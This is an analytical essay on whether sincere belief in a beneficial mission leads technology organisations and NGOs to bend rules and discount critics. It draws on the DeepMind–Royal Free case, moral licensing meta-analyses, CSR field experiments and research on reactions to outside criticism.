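# How sincere belief in a beneficial mission leads technology organisations to discount criticism

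## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Organisations that set out to do good sometimes bend rules, dismiss critics and miss warnings from their own staff. One explanation is that good intentions contribute to this, because people who are sure that their work helps others see less need to stop and check. DeepMind, Google's London AI company, gave a version of this explanation in July 2017, after the UK's data protection regulator found fault with the use of hospital patients' records to test a DeepMind app. Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* that in its "determination to achieve quick impact" the company had underestimated the complexity of the health service and of the rules on patient data.

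The claim is that believing an organisation does good has three effects on the people in it. They follow rules less strictly, because a rule that delays the work seems to harm the people the work would help. (Psychologists have a related idea, moral licensing, in which doing a good deed makes people readier to allow themselves a questionable one.) They discount outside critics, who seem not to understand the work or not to care enough about its purpose. And staff with doubts keep quiet, because they do not want to damage a cause they share. Each effect needs its own evidence, since a company may obey every rule and still ignore its critics. The effects can also reinforce each other. If staff keep quiet, the organisation will tend to hear of a breach late, and from an outsider it already distrusts.

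The closest research parallel concerns non-governmental organisations (NGOs). *Exploring the Dark Side of NGO Moral Goodness*, a conceptual paper, proposes that people who work in NGOs can come to glorify the organisation's mission, morals and people, which it calls the "NGO halo". It describes three ways the halo can lead to misconduct: moral justification (putting the mission ahead of everything else), moral superiority (putting the organisation's own morals above the law or other people's norms) and moral naivety (trusting colleagues instead of checking on them). *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023) applied the idea to 34 interviews with NGO staff and volunteers, which yielded 151 cases of unethical behaviour of 17 types. The researchers attributed 22% of the cases to moral justification, 25% to moral superiority and 45% to moral naivety.

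The size of that last share is surprising. ERNOP (2024), a European network for research on philanthropy, describes moral naivety as the belief that everyone in an NGO is inherently good. Someone who believes that never weighs a rule against the mission, because there seems to be nothing to look into. Still, the percentages show how the researchers classified the cases, not what caused them. Because all 151 cases involved misconduct, we can't tell how much the halo contributed without comparing them with NGOs whose people glorified the mission and behaved well, or with ordinary firms that had the same misconduct but no halo.

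### Sincere belief and discounting

Sincere belief in a mission means that leaders or staff are really convinced that the organisation's work benefits others. A mission statement that serves as cover does not count. The conviction can be sincere even if it is mistaken, and some groups in an organisation, such as the founders, may hold it when others, such as the sales team, do not. It also differs from confidence in a particular product, since an engineer can believe wholeheartedly in better kidney care and still have serious doubts about the company's app.

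Discounting a criticism means giving it less weight than its evidence warrants. This needs a benchmark, since organisations receive plenty of bad criticism and are right to reject it. Economists who study motivated reasoning (testing unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, usually without noticing) have a convenient one. In the model of *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), a motivated reasoner behaves as if she had received an extra piece of evidence in favour of what she would like to be true. For a yes-or-no question this comes to:

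log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × motive

The prior odds are what she believed beforehand, the likelihood ratio is the strength of the new evidence, and φ sets how strongly her wishes affect her conclusion. If φ is zero, or if she has no stake in the answer, she updates exactly as probability theory requires. The same manager could therefore judge complaints about the office heating fairly and still be unfair about complaints that concern the mission.

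Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its product has a certain fault, and a critic presents evidence that is four times as likely if the fault exists as if it does not. The odds should move from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. A team that stays at 10% has discounted the criticism, but a team that moves to 31% has not, even though it still thinks the critic is probably wrong. Both teams might send the critic the same polite rejection, so a rejection alone is weak evidence of discounting. Whether the team then investigates is better evidence, because a 31% chance of a serious fault is usually worth investigating.

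In practice, people will also disagree about how strong the evidence was and whether the team's initial confidence was justified. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) avoids both problems with an experiment. Participants give a median guess for some factual quantity, so they consider the truth equally likely to be above or below it. They then receive a message that the answer is higher, or lower, than their guess, and judge whether the message is true. Neither direction is more believable, so an unbiased participant should rate both alike, and any gap in the ratings reflects what the participant wanted to hear. Real criticism almost never allows such a clean test, because a regulator's letter, for example, contains a lot of information that a fair reader should take into account.

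### Four rival explanations

Much of what the chain predicts would also happen for duller reasons.

Money is the obvious alternative explanation, since a company that earns more by ignoring a rule has a motive to ignore it whether or not it believes in a mission. Palmer and Weiss (2021), in *The Unique Vulnerabilities of Entrepreneurial Ventures to Misconduct*, apply eight standard causes of organisational misconduct to startups, and perverse incentives are among them. Venture investors sit on the boards that should discipline founders, but they have reason to protect the valuation because they hope to sell within a few years. Founders also often choose directors who will not look closely.

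Under competition, by contrast, an organisation may cut corners reluctantly, for fear that a rival will get there first. The sociologist Diane Vaughan built an early theory of misconduct on this pressure. In her summary in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), competition and scarcity push organisations to break rules, their internal structure provides the opportunity, and regulators fail to deter them.

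Another possible explanation is ignorance of the rules, because young organisations often employ nobody whose job is to know them. Palmer and Weiss cite the US securities regulator's finding that Tesla had no procedure for deciding whether Elon Musk's tweets contained information that the company had to disclose. DeepMind's admission that it underestimated the rules fits this explanation about as well as the one about belief.

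Finally, deceit means that leaders know the public story is false. Palmer and Weiss cite Nikola, a truck startup that released a video of its truck apparently driving down a highway under its own power, although the truck did not work.

The explanations lead to different expectations about what an investigator would find.

| Explanation | Private documents | Costs for its principles | Once shown to be wrong |
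|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Match public claims; answer doubts by appeal to the mission | Accepts some, even where nobody is watching | Resists at first, then corrects the error as a harm to the mission |
| Money | Weigh revenue, valuation and likely penalties | Accepts few that do not pay for themselves | Corrects when the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Competition | Dwell on rivals and deadlines | Accepts those that rivals also bear | Corrects if doing so will not cost it the lead |
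| Ignorance of the rules | Show no sign that anyone considered the rule | No clear prediction | Corrects promptly on learning the rule |
| Deceit | Contradict public claims | Accepts only those that keep up appearances | Conceals, and corrects only what others expose |

These tests differ in strength. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011), a guide to drawing causal conclusions from within a single case, describes a "hoop" test as one that a hypothesis must pass to survive, although passing does not confirm it. Agreement between private documents and public claims is a hoop test for sincerity. Leaders who scoff in private at their public claims fail it, but leaders who are sincere may still have broken the rule for money. Passing Collier's "smoking-gun" test strongly supports a hypothesis, while failing weakens it only somewhat. A sacrifice by the organisation comes close to this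 kind of test, provided that the organisation could not expect to recover the loss through reputation or sales. Self-correction is weaker evidence, which Collier would call a "straw in the wind", because every row of the table allows for some of it. What prompted the correction and how long it took are more informative.

*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) is an example of the document test. It compared 187 internal and public documents from the oil company. It found that 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans, while 81% of the company's "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of newspaper editorials, expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded in the Los Angeles Times that the company had misled the public (*Yes, ExxonMobil misled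 the public*, 2017). The gap is very hard to reconcile with sincere public statements by the company as a whole. It is weaker evidence about any one person's sincerity, because scientists wrote the papers and the advertisements had a different purpose and audience.

Private records can also clear people of wrongdoing. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission reported that NASA managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a launch schedule. Vaughan chose the case because it looked like textbook misconduct. She had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, and in the thirteenth month of the project she compared the three most controversial "violations" with the agency's written procedures. All of them complied. "My hypothesis went into the trash can," she writes. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*,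 she found instead that engineers kept repairing a faulty seal, the shuttle kept returning safely, and the agency gradually came to treat the fault as an acceptable risk. This does not fit neatly into any row of the table. It also shows why researchers should establish that someone broke a rule before asking why. Few researchers get such an archive. Vaughan had hers because the commission could compel NASA to hand over its files, and she notes that access to written records is the usual obstacle in research on misconduct.

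The explanations can also be true together. A 2019 addendum to Collier's article stresses that rival hypotheses do not always exclude one another, and Palmer and Weiss's account of WeWork, the office-rental company, is a good example. They write that its founder, Adam Neumann, started it to advance a personal new-age philosophy. He later charged it $5.9 million for the use of the word "We". Belief may also act through one of the rival explanations. Palmer and Weiss argue that founders who see a venture as an extension of themselves want its success more, and so feel more strain when honest means are not enough. On that view, passion leads to misconduct without anyone reasoning that the mission excuses it. For most organisations, then, the useful question is how much belief adds to pressures that would exist anyway.

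### The trouble with famous cases

Writers on this subject understandably pick cases that ended badly, but plenty of successful organisations also ignored their critics, and their founders now get credit for vision. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), the management scholar Jerker Denrell observes that people describe essentially the same behaviour as visionary after a good outcome and reckless after a bad one. If successful organisations dismissed critics as often as failed ones did, then dismissing critics does not explain the failures. It may still count as discounting, because the definition depends on the evidence available at the time. A founder who ignores a sound warning and succeeds by luck has discounted it just as much as one who fails.

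Selecting cases by their outcome can measurably distort a study's findings. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, tracked 662,868 words that first appeared in the New York Times from 1990 onwards. Only about 3% reached ten mentions in a year. When Denrell and Kovács restricted the analysis to words that had once been popular, as most studies of fashions do, they overestimated how far a recent rise in popularity produces a further rise. The same error applies to studies of corporate ethics, because a cause looks powerful when the sample leaves out cases where it was present and nothing much happened.

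Scandals also reveal only the misconduct that somebody noticed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much goes unnoticed by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after the Enron scandal of 2001. These clients, roughly a fifth of large listed US companies, suddenly faced new auditors and suspicious journalists. The researchers assumed that these companies had been no more fraudulent than others beforehand, and compared how much old fraud came to light under heavy and ordinary scrutiny. They put the chance of detection at about one in three, which implies that the true rate of fraud is about three times the detected rate. Misconduct at startups is probably even harder to detect. Palmer and Weiss point out that many startups fail before any authority takes an interest, that private companies disclose little, and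 that new business models often operate where the law is unclear.

Low detection is a bigger problem if the rate differs between companies, as it may well do. Suppose that ten of 100 companies with a strong mission break the law, and so do ten of 100 companies without one. Journalists like stories about admired companies doing wrong, so they might uncover half of the offenders in the first group and a fifth in the second. The public record would then contain five scandals from mission-driven companies and two from the others. A reader of that record would conclude that a strong mission makes misconduct more than twice as likely, although it makes no difference in this example.

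Sincerity is also hard to test because nobody can observe it. Outsiders infer it from what people say and what they give up. Statements made after a regulator has ruled are weak evidence of it, and sincere belief is the most flattering of the five explanations in the table, since it implies that the organisation was in too much of a hurry to help. DeepMind's statement deserves some caution for these reasons, but also some credit, because the regulator's findings concerned the hospital and the company volunteered faults of its own.

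### What better evidence would look like

A stronger study would measure conviction across many organisations before anyone knew which of them would end in scandal, and it would keep those that succeeded without incident in the sample. A tool for measuring it now exists, at least for charities. De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein (2025), in *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, developed the first scale for the NGO halo and found that higher scores went with more unethical behaviour. The underlying research by de Bruin Cardoso draws on two studies with 804 participants in total. It remains unclear whether the belief causes the behaviour. People who have taken part in something questionable have a reason to tell themselves that their organisation is noble, which would produce the same correlation. Measuring the same organisations repeatedly would help to separate the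 two explanations.

The count of breaches should come from routine audits or random inspections, so that it does not depend on who attracts reporters. A burst of scrutiny that falls on organisations regardless of their mission, as happened after Andersen collapsed, would provide an even better test. To study outside criticism, researchers could show the same complaint, with evidence of known strength, to staff with strong and weak conviction, and vary only its apparent author. Dissent is harder to measure because silence leaves no record, but a researcher could ask staff anonymously what worries them about a project and then check how many of those worries anyone raised at the meeting that approved it.

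## How a good purpose loosens compliance with rules

An engineer at a health software company wants to test a new sepsis alert on real patients' records. The hospital first requires a privacy approval, which will take six weeks. She starts the trial anyway and plans to file the paperwork later. Similarly, the Royal Free hospital completed its privacy assessment only after DeepMind had received patients' records. A good purpose could have led the engineer to do this in at least three ways. Researchers have mostly studied them separately, and evidence for one does little to confirm or rule out the others.

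### Three ways to skip an approval

In moral licensing, unrelated good deeds make it easier to excuse breaking a rule. The engineer has spent years writing software for sick people, and one missing approval seems small beside that. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* (Bouzzine and Lueg, 2023), a review of how corporate social responsibility (CSR) might lead to wrongdoing, distinguishes two mechanisms. With moral credits, she knows that skipping the approval is wrong but feels that her good work has earned her an exception. With moral credentials, her good work changes how the act looks. She so plainly cares about patients that it is hard to imagine her being careless with their records, so she and her colleagues see only late paperwork.

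An employer's good deeds may also make employees feel licensed, even those who have done nothing especially good themselves. Ong and colleagues suggest this in *Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?*, citing experiments in which people felt licensed by the good deeds of a partner or of other members of their group.

Noble-cause reasoning concerns the future rather than the past. Here the engineer skips the approval because she thinks patients will die of sepsis during the six weeks. The idea comes from the study of policing. In 1980 the sociologist Carl Klockars described the "Dirty Harry problem", named after the 1971 film in which a detective tortures a suspect to find a kidnapped girl, who is already dead. Klockars asked when a good end could justify such means. He pointed out that the officer must be right that the suspect is guilty,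 that he has the information, and that no legal method is available. Klockars accepted that the dilemma could be real, but argued that the authorities should still punish officers who use dirty means. He thought the danger lay in finding a comfortable answer.

The engineer's argument also depends on three factual claims: that the alert works, that the delay causes deaths, and that there is no quicker legitimate route, such as asking the hospital for an urgent review. She could check all three, but it is hard for her to doubt that the alert works, because she built it and believes in it.

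She may also be thinking mainly of her company, which will lose a customer if the trial is delayed. In 2010 Elizabeth Umphress and colleagues called wrongdoing meant to benefit one's organisation "unethical pro-organisational behaviour". One item in their questionnaire is whether employees have held back a refund from a customer whom the company overcharged by accident. People can do this out of loyalty, or because they feel they owe the company something, without believing in a mission. The researchers found that employees who identified with their employer were more willing to behave this way if they also believed strongly in returning favours.

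The routes lead to different behaviour if the facts change a little. If the six weeks would harm no patient, noble-cause reasoning gives the engineer no excuse, but licensing still does. If the trial would help patients but lose the company money, she might go ahead for the cause, but not out of loyalty to the company. Licensing can excuse the widest range of breaches, because the breach does not have to serve a good end. An engineer who feels she has earned some leeway could use it to pad her expenses.

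### Moral licensing in the laboratory

Licensing has by far the largest experimental literature, beginning with work by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in 2001. In one of their experiments, students chose between applicants for a job. For some students, the strongest applicant was a woman or a black person, and most chose that applicant. All the students then read about a different job, described so that a man or a white person might seem to fit it better. Those who had had the chance to show that they were not prejudiced were more willing to say that the second job suited a man or a white person. They had given up nothing in their first choice, since they had only picked the best candidate.

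In 2015 Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg combined 91 studies of moral licensing, with 7,397 participants in total. On average, people who had done or recalled something good then behaved worse than a comparison group by 0.31 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, about 62% of them behaved worse than the average member of the comparison group.

Publication bias probably explains some of that effect. Journals have tended to prefer positive results, so small studies that find no licensing are less likely to be published, and the average of the published studies is too high. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott re-analysed the data with two methods that try to correct for this. One gave an effect of 0.18 and the other an effect of about zero. The methods rely on different assumptions about which studies are missing, and it is hard to say which is right because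 nobody can see those studies.

A newer meta-analysis, led by Amanda Rotella, may explain why the results vary so much. It covers more than 100 experiments and compares those in which someone observed the participant's good deed with those in which nobody did. The licensing effect was above 0.6 standard deviations with an observer and below 0.15 without one. This suggests that people relax mainly because others already think well of them, and much less because they think well of themselves.

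That fits poorly with the claim about sincere belief. If the licence comes from admiration, an admired company is at risk whether or not its staff believe in the mission, and there is little risk at a company whose staff believe in it but get little admiration for it. Culture may matter too. Bouzzine and Lueg describe research that found licensing was stronger in North America than in Western Europe, and weak or reversed in Southeast Asia.

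### Experiments with charitable employers

Laboratory studies mostly concern a person's own good deeds. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni tested whether an employer's good deeds have the same effect. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to transcribe images, without telling them that they were in a study. They paid the workers partly in advance to tempt them to take the money and leave. Workers could also cheat by reporting readable images as unreadable. Some workers read that the employer would give an amount equal to a percentage of its wage bill to the education programmes of UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. Some of these workers also read that the gift was "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project".

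The final version of *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021) reports on more than 1,500 workers. When the employer introduced its charity message, 24% more of them shirked. The increase is relative, so if 20 in 100 workers would have cheated anyway, about 25 did so after reading the message. (A figure of 20% is also in circulation. It comes from the 2017 working paper, in which List and Momeni reported on more than 3,000 workers.)

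Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* gives more detail from the earlier version. The wording that credited the workers had the largest effect, with 30% more cheaters than in the group that read no message. The quality of the transcriptions hardly changed. In a second experiment, List and Momeni moved part of the wage into the charity budget. Cheating rose by 25% when they moved 5% of the wage and by 53% when they moved 29%. The larger donation may explain the larger increase, but the workers also earned less, which may itself be a reason to cheat.

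Vanessa Burbano and Bennett Chiles, of Columbia Business School, ran similar experiments and got the opposite result. In the earlier one, reported in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (2018), they hired 697 workers to make five market research calls each for a company that sold glasses. The researchers secretly owned the phone numbers and made sure that nobody answered, so an honest worker would have left five voicemails. Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold, while others read that customers got a second pair free.

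The average worker falsely reported 2.5 of the five voicemails. Among workers who had not signed an honesty pledge, the charity message reduced this by 0.65 voicemails, or about a quarter, slightly more than the pledge alone did. The message did not reduce how often workers invented survey answers to claim a bonus. Burbano and Chiles suspect that some people will tell this more serious kind of lie whatever their employer stands for.

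In the second, much larger experiment in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2022) hired 3,907 people, again on Mechanical Turk, to copy information into contact forms on five websites. The job took about ten minutes and paid $1.50. The researchers owned the websites, so they could see who had filled in the forms. Some workers read that the employer gave 5% of its profits to the community and the environment. Of these workers, 18.8% skipped at least one website and 8.7% claimed a bonus dishonestly, compared with 22.0% and 10.7% of workers who saw no message.

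Differences of that size could still be due to chance. After adjusting for the workers' characteristics, Burbano and Chiles estimate that the message reduced skipping by five percentage points and false claims by three, and the estimate for skipping is reasonably firm. But they also adjust for the time each worker spent on the job, which is questionable because skipping websites makes the job shorter. The raw figures are probably a safer guide to the size of the effect, which is modest and shows no sign of the increase that List and Momeni found.

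Burbano and Chiles also told some workers that the employer would review 5% of jobs for quality. This warning alone reduced cheating, but adding a message about the employer's values reduced it little further. The share of workers who agreed that the employer trusted them fell from 78.1% to 72.3%. A company that relies on shared values to keep its staff honest may lose some of that benefit when it starts checking on them, although this part of the analysis was exploratory.

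### Why the results might differ

Burbano and Chiles think the effect of a company's good deeds on cheating depends on who gets the credit. In List and Momeni's experiment, they note, the increase in cheating was statistically significant only when the message said that the donation was made on the workers' behalf. Burbano and Chiles's own messages praised the company and left the workers out. On this account, people feel freer to cheat when they can count a good deed as their own, but feel worse about cheating an employer they see as good.

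Another result of the 2022 experiment fits this explanation. Workers who said they volunteered or gave to charity more often than the median were three percentage points more likely to skip websites and four points more likely to claim a bonus dishonestly. Burbano and Chiles worried that cheats might have exaggerated their good works afterwards to feel better, so they surveyed the workers again four months later under another employer's name. About half replied, and their answers showed the same pattern. Burbano and Chiles acknowledge that people who lie to employers may also lie about their charitable giving.

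The explanation is plausible, but List and Momeni's experiment is weaker evidence for it than it may seem, because finding a significant effect for one wording and not for the other does not establish that the two wordings had different effects. If the explanation is right, how a company talks to its staff matters a great deal. Telling them "You are saving lives", as leaders of mission-driven companies like to do, could be riskier than telling them "We give away 5% of our profits", which should be fairly safe.

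Workers' opinion of their employer's motives may also matter. In *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, Cassar and Meier (2018) argue that workers treat a charitable incentive as a clue to what the firm is like, and that it backfires if the firm seems to be using charity to make money. According to Chicago Booth, they asked about 3,000 temporary workers to write advertising slogans, and then to write more. Without a donation, 61% completed the second round, compared with 52% when the employer offered a donation to Doctors Without Borders. Making the donation depend on the extra slogans reduced the share further. However, the experiment measured effort, and people can put in less effort without becoming dishonest.

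A survey in Burbano and Chiles's 2018 paper measured something closer to dishonesty. About 200 full-time US employees imagined working for the glasses company and said how likely they would be to lie about their calls. Reading about the free glasses for children made participants less willing to lie if they agreed that the employer was "doing good", and more willing if they disagreed. Belief in the employer's goodness seems to go with more honesty here, the opposite of what we would expect if a good purpose simply loosened compliance. However, participants rated the employer after saying whether they would lie, so those who had said they would may have rated it lower to justify their answer.

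The temptations also differed. List and Momeni's workers already had some of their money, while Burbano and Chiles's workers could lose their pay and their platform rating if the employer caught them. Nobody seems to have tested the two designs together, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the message and how much from the job.

### Meaningful work

Ong and colleagues propose that an employer's good deeds affect employees differently depending on whether they find their work meaningful. Employees who find their work meaningful should take the good deeds as encouragement to do more themselves. Those who work only for the money should be more likely to feel that the company has already done their share. The researchers tested this in three studies, all of which measured generosity or helpfulness.

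In the first study, 152 working adults answered questions about their employer, their sense of calling, their volunteering, and how much of a possible $50 prize they would give to charity. The second was an experiment with 240 Mechanical Turk workers. Some read about Amazon's environmental and charitable work, and others about its success in retail. They also read either a researcher's account of discoveries made with workers' help or another worker's account of the extra income. Reading about Amazon's good works raised the average donation from $11.26 to $16.29 among those who had read about the discoveries, but lowered it from $13.83 to $11.40 among those who had read about the income. In the third study, the supervisors of 215 employees reported how much each employee helped colleagues.

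In each study, the effect of a responsible employer depended on how meaningful people found their work, as Ong and colleagues had predicted. The evidence for the licensing half of this finding was weaker. Among people who found little meaning in their work, none of the three studies alone showed a statistically significant fall in generosity or helpfulness, and the third showed almost no relationship. Ong and colleagues found a small negative correlation of −0.084 only when they pooled the studies, and its 95% confidence interval just excluded zero (−0.159 to −0.001). The positive correlation among people with meaningful work was somewhat larger, at 0.128, and better supported.

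This result counts against the simple claim. People who join a company to cure diseases or teach children usually find their work meaningful, so they should be the least prone to this kind of licensing. If the finding holds, bored contractors might pose a greater compliance risk to a mission-driven company than employees who believe in its mission.

Yet that reassurance applies only to licensing. Noble-cause reasoning should be strongest in the people who care most about the result, because they give the most weight to the good that breaking a rule might do. An engineer who believes that her alert saves lives has a reason to skip the approval step, and a colleague who only wants to be paid lacks that reason. Ong and colleagues expect meaningful work in a responsible organisation to reduce unethical behaviour as well, but they did not test this. Their prediction seems most likely to fail when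 people break rules to serve the mission.

### From ten-minute jobs to companies

The workers in these field experiments did a short job for a stranger, alone and at home, after reading a sentence or two about the employer's good works. They had no colleagues or manager, and they had not spent years working for the cause. Burbano and Chiles argue that this makes their estimates conservative, since people who stay longer with an employer should respond more strongly to its values. They also caution that in ordinary workplaces the organisation's culture may matter more than any message. The experiments show that a few words about an employer's goodness can change how honestly strangers behave, but they don't show which direction the effect would take in a hospital or a technology company.

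The experiments of List and Momeni and of Burbano and Chiles are also hard to apply to the engineer's case because they study workers who cheat their employer. The engineer's kind of breach helps the employer, at least at first, and puts patients or users at risk. Burbano and Chiles, who deliberately studied misconduct that harms the organisation, explain their result by saying that workers who share a company's values support its goals and so do not want to damage it. The same attachment could make an employee more willing to break a rule that hinders the company, as research on unethical pro-organisational behaviour suggests. A strong mission could quite possibly lead staff to refuse to falsify their timesheets but willingly skip a privacy review.

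Burbano and Chiles cite several experiments in which people justified dishonesty by its benefits to others. Scott Wiltermuth, for example, found in 2011 that people cheated more when they split the proceeds with someone else than when they kept everything. This supports part of noble-cause reasoning, that a breach is easier to excuse when someone else benefits. But the beneficiary in such experiments is usually another participant who gets a little money. A cause that someone has worked on for years could tempt them much more strongly to break rules. It could also make them more careful, because a scandal would damage the cause.

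The evidence on whole companies is thin. Bouzzine and Lueg describe a study by Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong, who followed 49 leaders of Fortune 500 companies from 1996 to 2002. Companies with a better record of social responsibility went on to behave less responsibly, and the pattern was stronger where the chief executive cared about appearing moral. That fits the finding about observers and again suggests that the licence comes from reputation. But the sample is small, and although Ormiston and Wong controlled for company size, they could not assign good works at random. The extra scrutiny that admired companies attract could also explain part of the pattern.

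Bouzzine and Lueg also offer two examples, Volkswagen and Enron. Volkswagen published reports on its efforts to make greener cars before the public learned that it had rigged emissions tests. Kenneth Lay, who ran Enron, was a leading philanthropist before the company collapsed in one of the largest frauds in US history. Neither is good evidence of licensing, because a company that is cheating has an obvious reason to seek a good reputation.

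## How conviction lowers the weight given to critics

Suppose an outside researcher tells the engineer's company that its sepsis alert misses too many patients. The staff who read the complaint will notice who sent it and probably wonder about the sender's motives. They will look at the evidence, more or less carefully. If they have spent years on the alert, they will also feel what it would mean to have been wrong. Conviction could make them discount the complaint at any of these points. But psychologists have found much of the same discounting in people who have no mission, so it takes care to work out what conviction adds.

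### Who is speaking

People take the same criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from a member. Matthew Hornsey, a social psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues named this the intergroup sensitivity effect in 2002. They had Australians read comments about Australia by either a fellow Australian or a foreigner. Participants welcomed praise from both. They tolerated criticism from the Australian surprisingly well but became defensive when it came from the foreigner.

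In later experiments, Australians were just as defensive towards foreigners who had a lot of experience of Australia. In a 2004 article from the University of Queensland, Hornsey attributed this defensiveness to suspicion about the critic's motives, not to the critic knowing less about the country.

Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, complain that most of the classic experiments were too small and asked only for opinions, which participants could give without sacrificing anything. Their own experiment, which was larger and registered in advance, found the effect again in both opinions and behaviour. Their earlier paper, *Beyond motivated reasoning* (2018), reports five experiments, with 787 participants in total, in which group members gave up money to punish outsiders who had criticised them. *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution*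 (2022), a conference paper, adds experiments in which people put off their own tasks to argue with an outside critic. It also covers two registered reports, studies whose design a journal accepts before anyone collects the data, which confirmed the effect with 1,459 and 828 participants. The effect therefore looks solid, although the usual explanation, that people are protecting their own group, looks weak.

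Adelman and Verkuyten (2019), in *Rules of engagement*, tested that explanation on 808 ethnic Dutch adults. Participants read about a man in Gouda who had put up a poster about the reception of refugees. He had either a Dutch name, Johan Kok, or a Middle Eastern one, Yusuf Hamdi, and his poster blamed either the Dutch or the refugees. Participants rated their agreement with him from 1 to 7.

| Critic | "The Dutch are the problem" | "Refugees are the problem" |
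|---|---|---|
| Johan Kok | 3.75 | 2.96 |
| Yusuf Hamdi | 2.92 | 3.21 |

Participants preferred whichever man criticised his own side, and how strongly they felt Dutch made no difference. If they had been protecting their own group, they should have preferred Kok whichever poster he put up. Thürmer and McCrea similarly found that bystanders who belonged to neither group objected to outside critics even more than the criticised group did. People seem to follow a general rule that you may criticise your own group but not others.

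If everyone gives outside critics less weight than insiders, the staff of a tobacco company should discount outsiders about as much as the staff of a children's charity. That is a problem for the claim that belief in a mission leads people to discount criticism. The preference for insiders may also be partly reasonable, because insiders often know more. Adelman and Verkuyten's participants thought internal critics were both more constructive and more expert, which fits less well with Hornsey's view that expertise hardly matters.

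The effect disappeared in one earlier experiment when the critic addressed a large public audience, as critics of technology companies usually do. In the Dutch study, however, a poster in a community centre got the same reception as one in a private window. *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) reports three experiments in which insiders lost their advantage when people felt that their group was under threat. A company in the middle of a scandal may therefore be no more receptive to criticism from its own staff than from reporters.

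### What the critic wants

If suspicion about motives is the cause, it matters how well people judge motives. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, studied this in groups openly at odds, asking 285 American Democrats and Republicans what motivated either their own party or the other one. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their own party's motives at an average of 4.47 for love of its own side and 3.63 for hatred of its opponents. They rated the other party's at 3.53 for love and 4.56 for hatred. Each side described the other as roughly the reverse of how that side described itself.

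Surveys of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians produced the same pattern, although Palestinians rated their own side's hatred almost as high as its love. In another Israeli sample, people who saw more hatred in Palestinians were less willing to negotiate. The correlation was only −0.23, so many people who saw hatred were still willing to negotiate.

The most useful result for organisations comes from the last study, in which Waytz and colleagues offered some of the 331 Democrats and Republicans money for judging the other party's motives accurately. Participants who were not offered money rated the other side's hatred (5.27) above its love (3.89), while those who were offered it rated love (4.70) above hatred (4.35). The paid participants may have just given the answer they expected the other party to give about itself. Even so, participants could evidently imagine a more generous account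 of their opponents, but most did not try until they had a reason to.

In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) say that nobody had replicated the basic finding before they did, with samples of 635 and 641 American partisans. The effect was large both times, and again three months later, though they had not preregistered the studies. People who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives but no better of their own party's.

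Companies and their critics are rarely as hostile as political parties, and none of these participants judged a criticism. But people can suspect a messenger's motives with much less provocation. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which people could win 50 cents by guessing whether a newspaper headline would have an odd or even number of words. A research assistant told those who guessed wrong that they had lost. They liked her less and thought she had hoped they would lose.

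Sincere belief could plausibly make such suspicion worse. A team that is sure its product saves lives will struggle to think of a good reason to oppose it, which leaves ignorance and malice as explanations. Replies to critics differ a good deal. DeepMind accused two academic critics of getting their facts wrong, a claim outsiders could check, whereas the startup Babylon Health called a critical doctor a troll.

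### How good the evidence is

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez published experiments on how people treat unwelcome evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reproduces the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's summary of this work. Ditto and Lopez told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who believed green was good news waited much longer before they accepted the result.

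In another of their experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it damning. They could stop once they reached a conclusion. Participants who liked the student kept turning over cards, hoping to find something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few, according to Decision Science News.

This is motivated reasoning, but it didn't require anyone to misread evidence, because the bias lay in when people stopped looking. A company can do the same by ordering a second study whenever the first is unfavourable. Suppose, for illustration, that the sepsis alert does not work and that any single study has a 20% chance of wrongly showing that it does. A team that accepts the first favourable result, but repeats an unfavourable study up to twice, has a 49% chance of ending up with a favourable one, even if every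 study is conducted honestly.

The usual defence of scrutinising unwelcome results more closely is that surprising results deserve a second look, and it is a good one. If the enzyme deficiency in Ditto and Lopez's experiments is rare, a positive result is more likely to be wrong than a negative one. Different mistakes also do different amounts of harm, and a company that withdraws a working alert may harm patients too. The experiments show that people apply different standards to welcome and unwelcome results, but it is harder to say how much of the difference is excessive.

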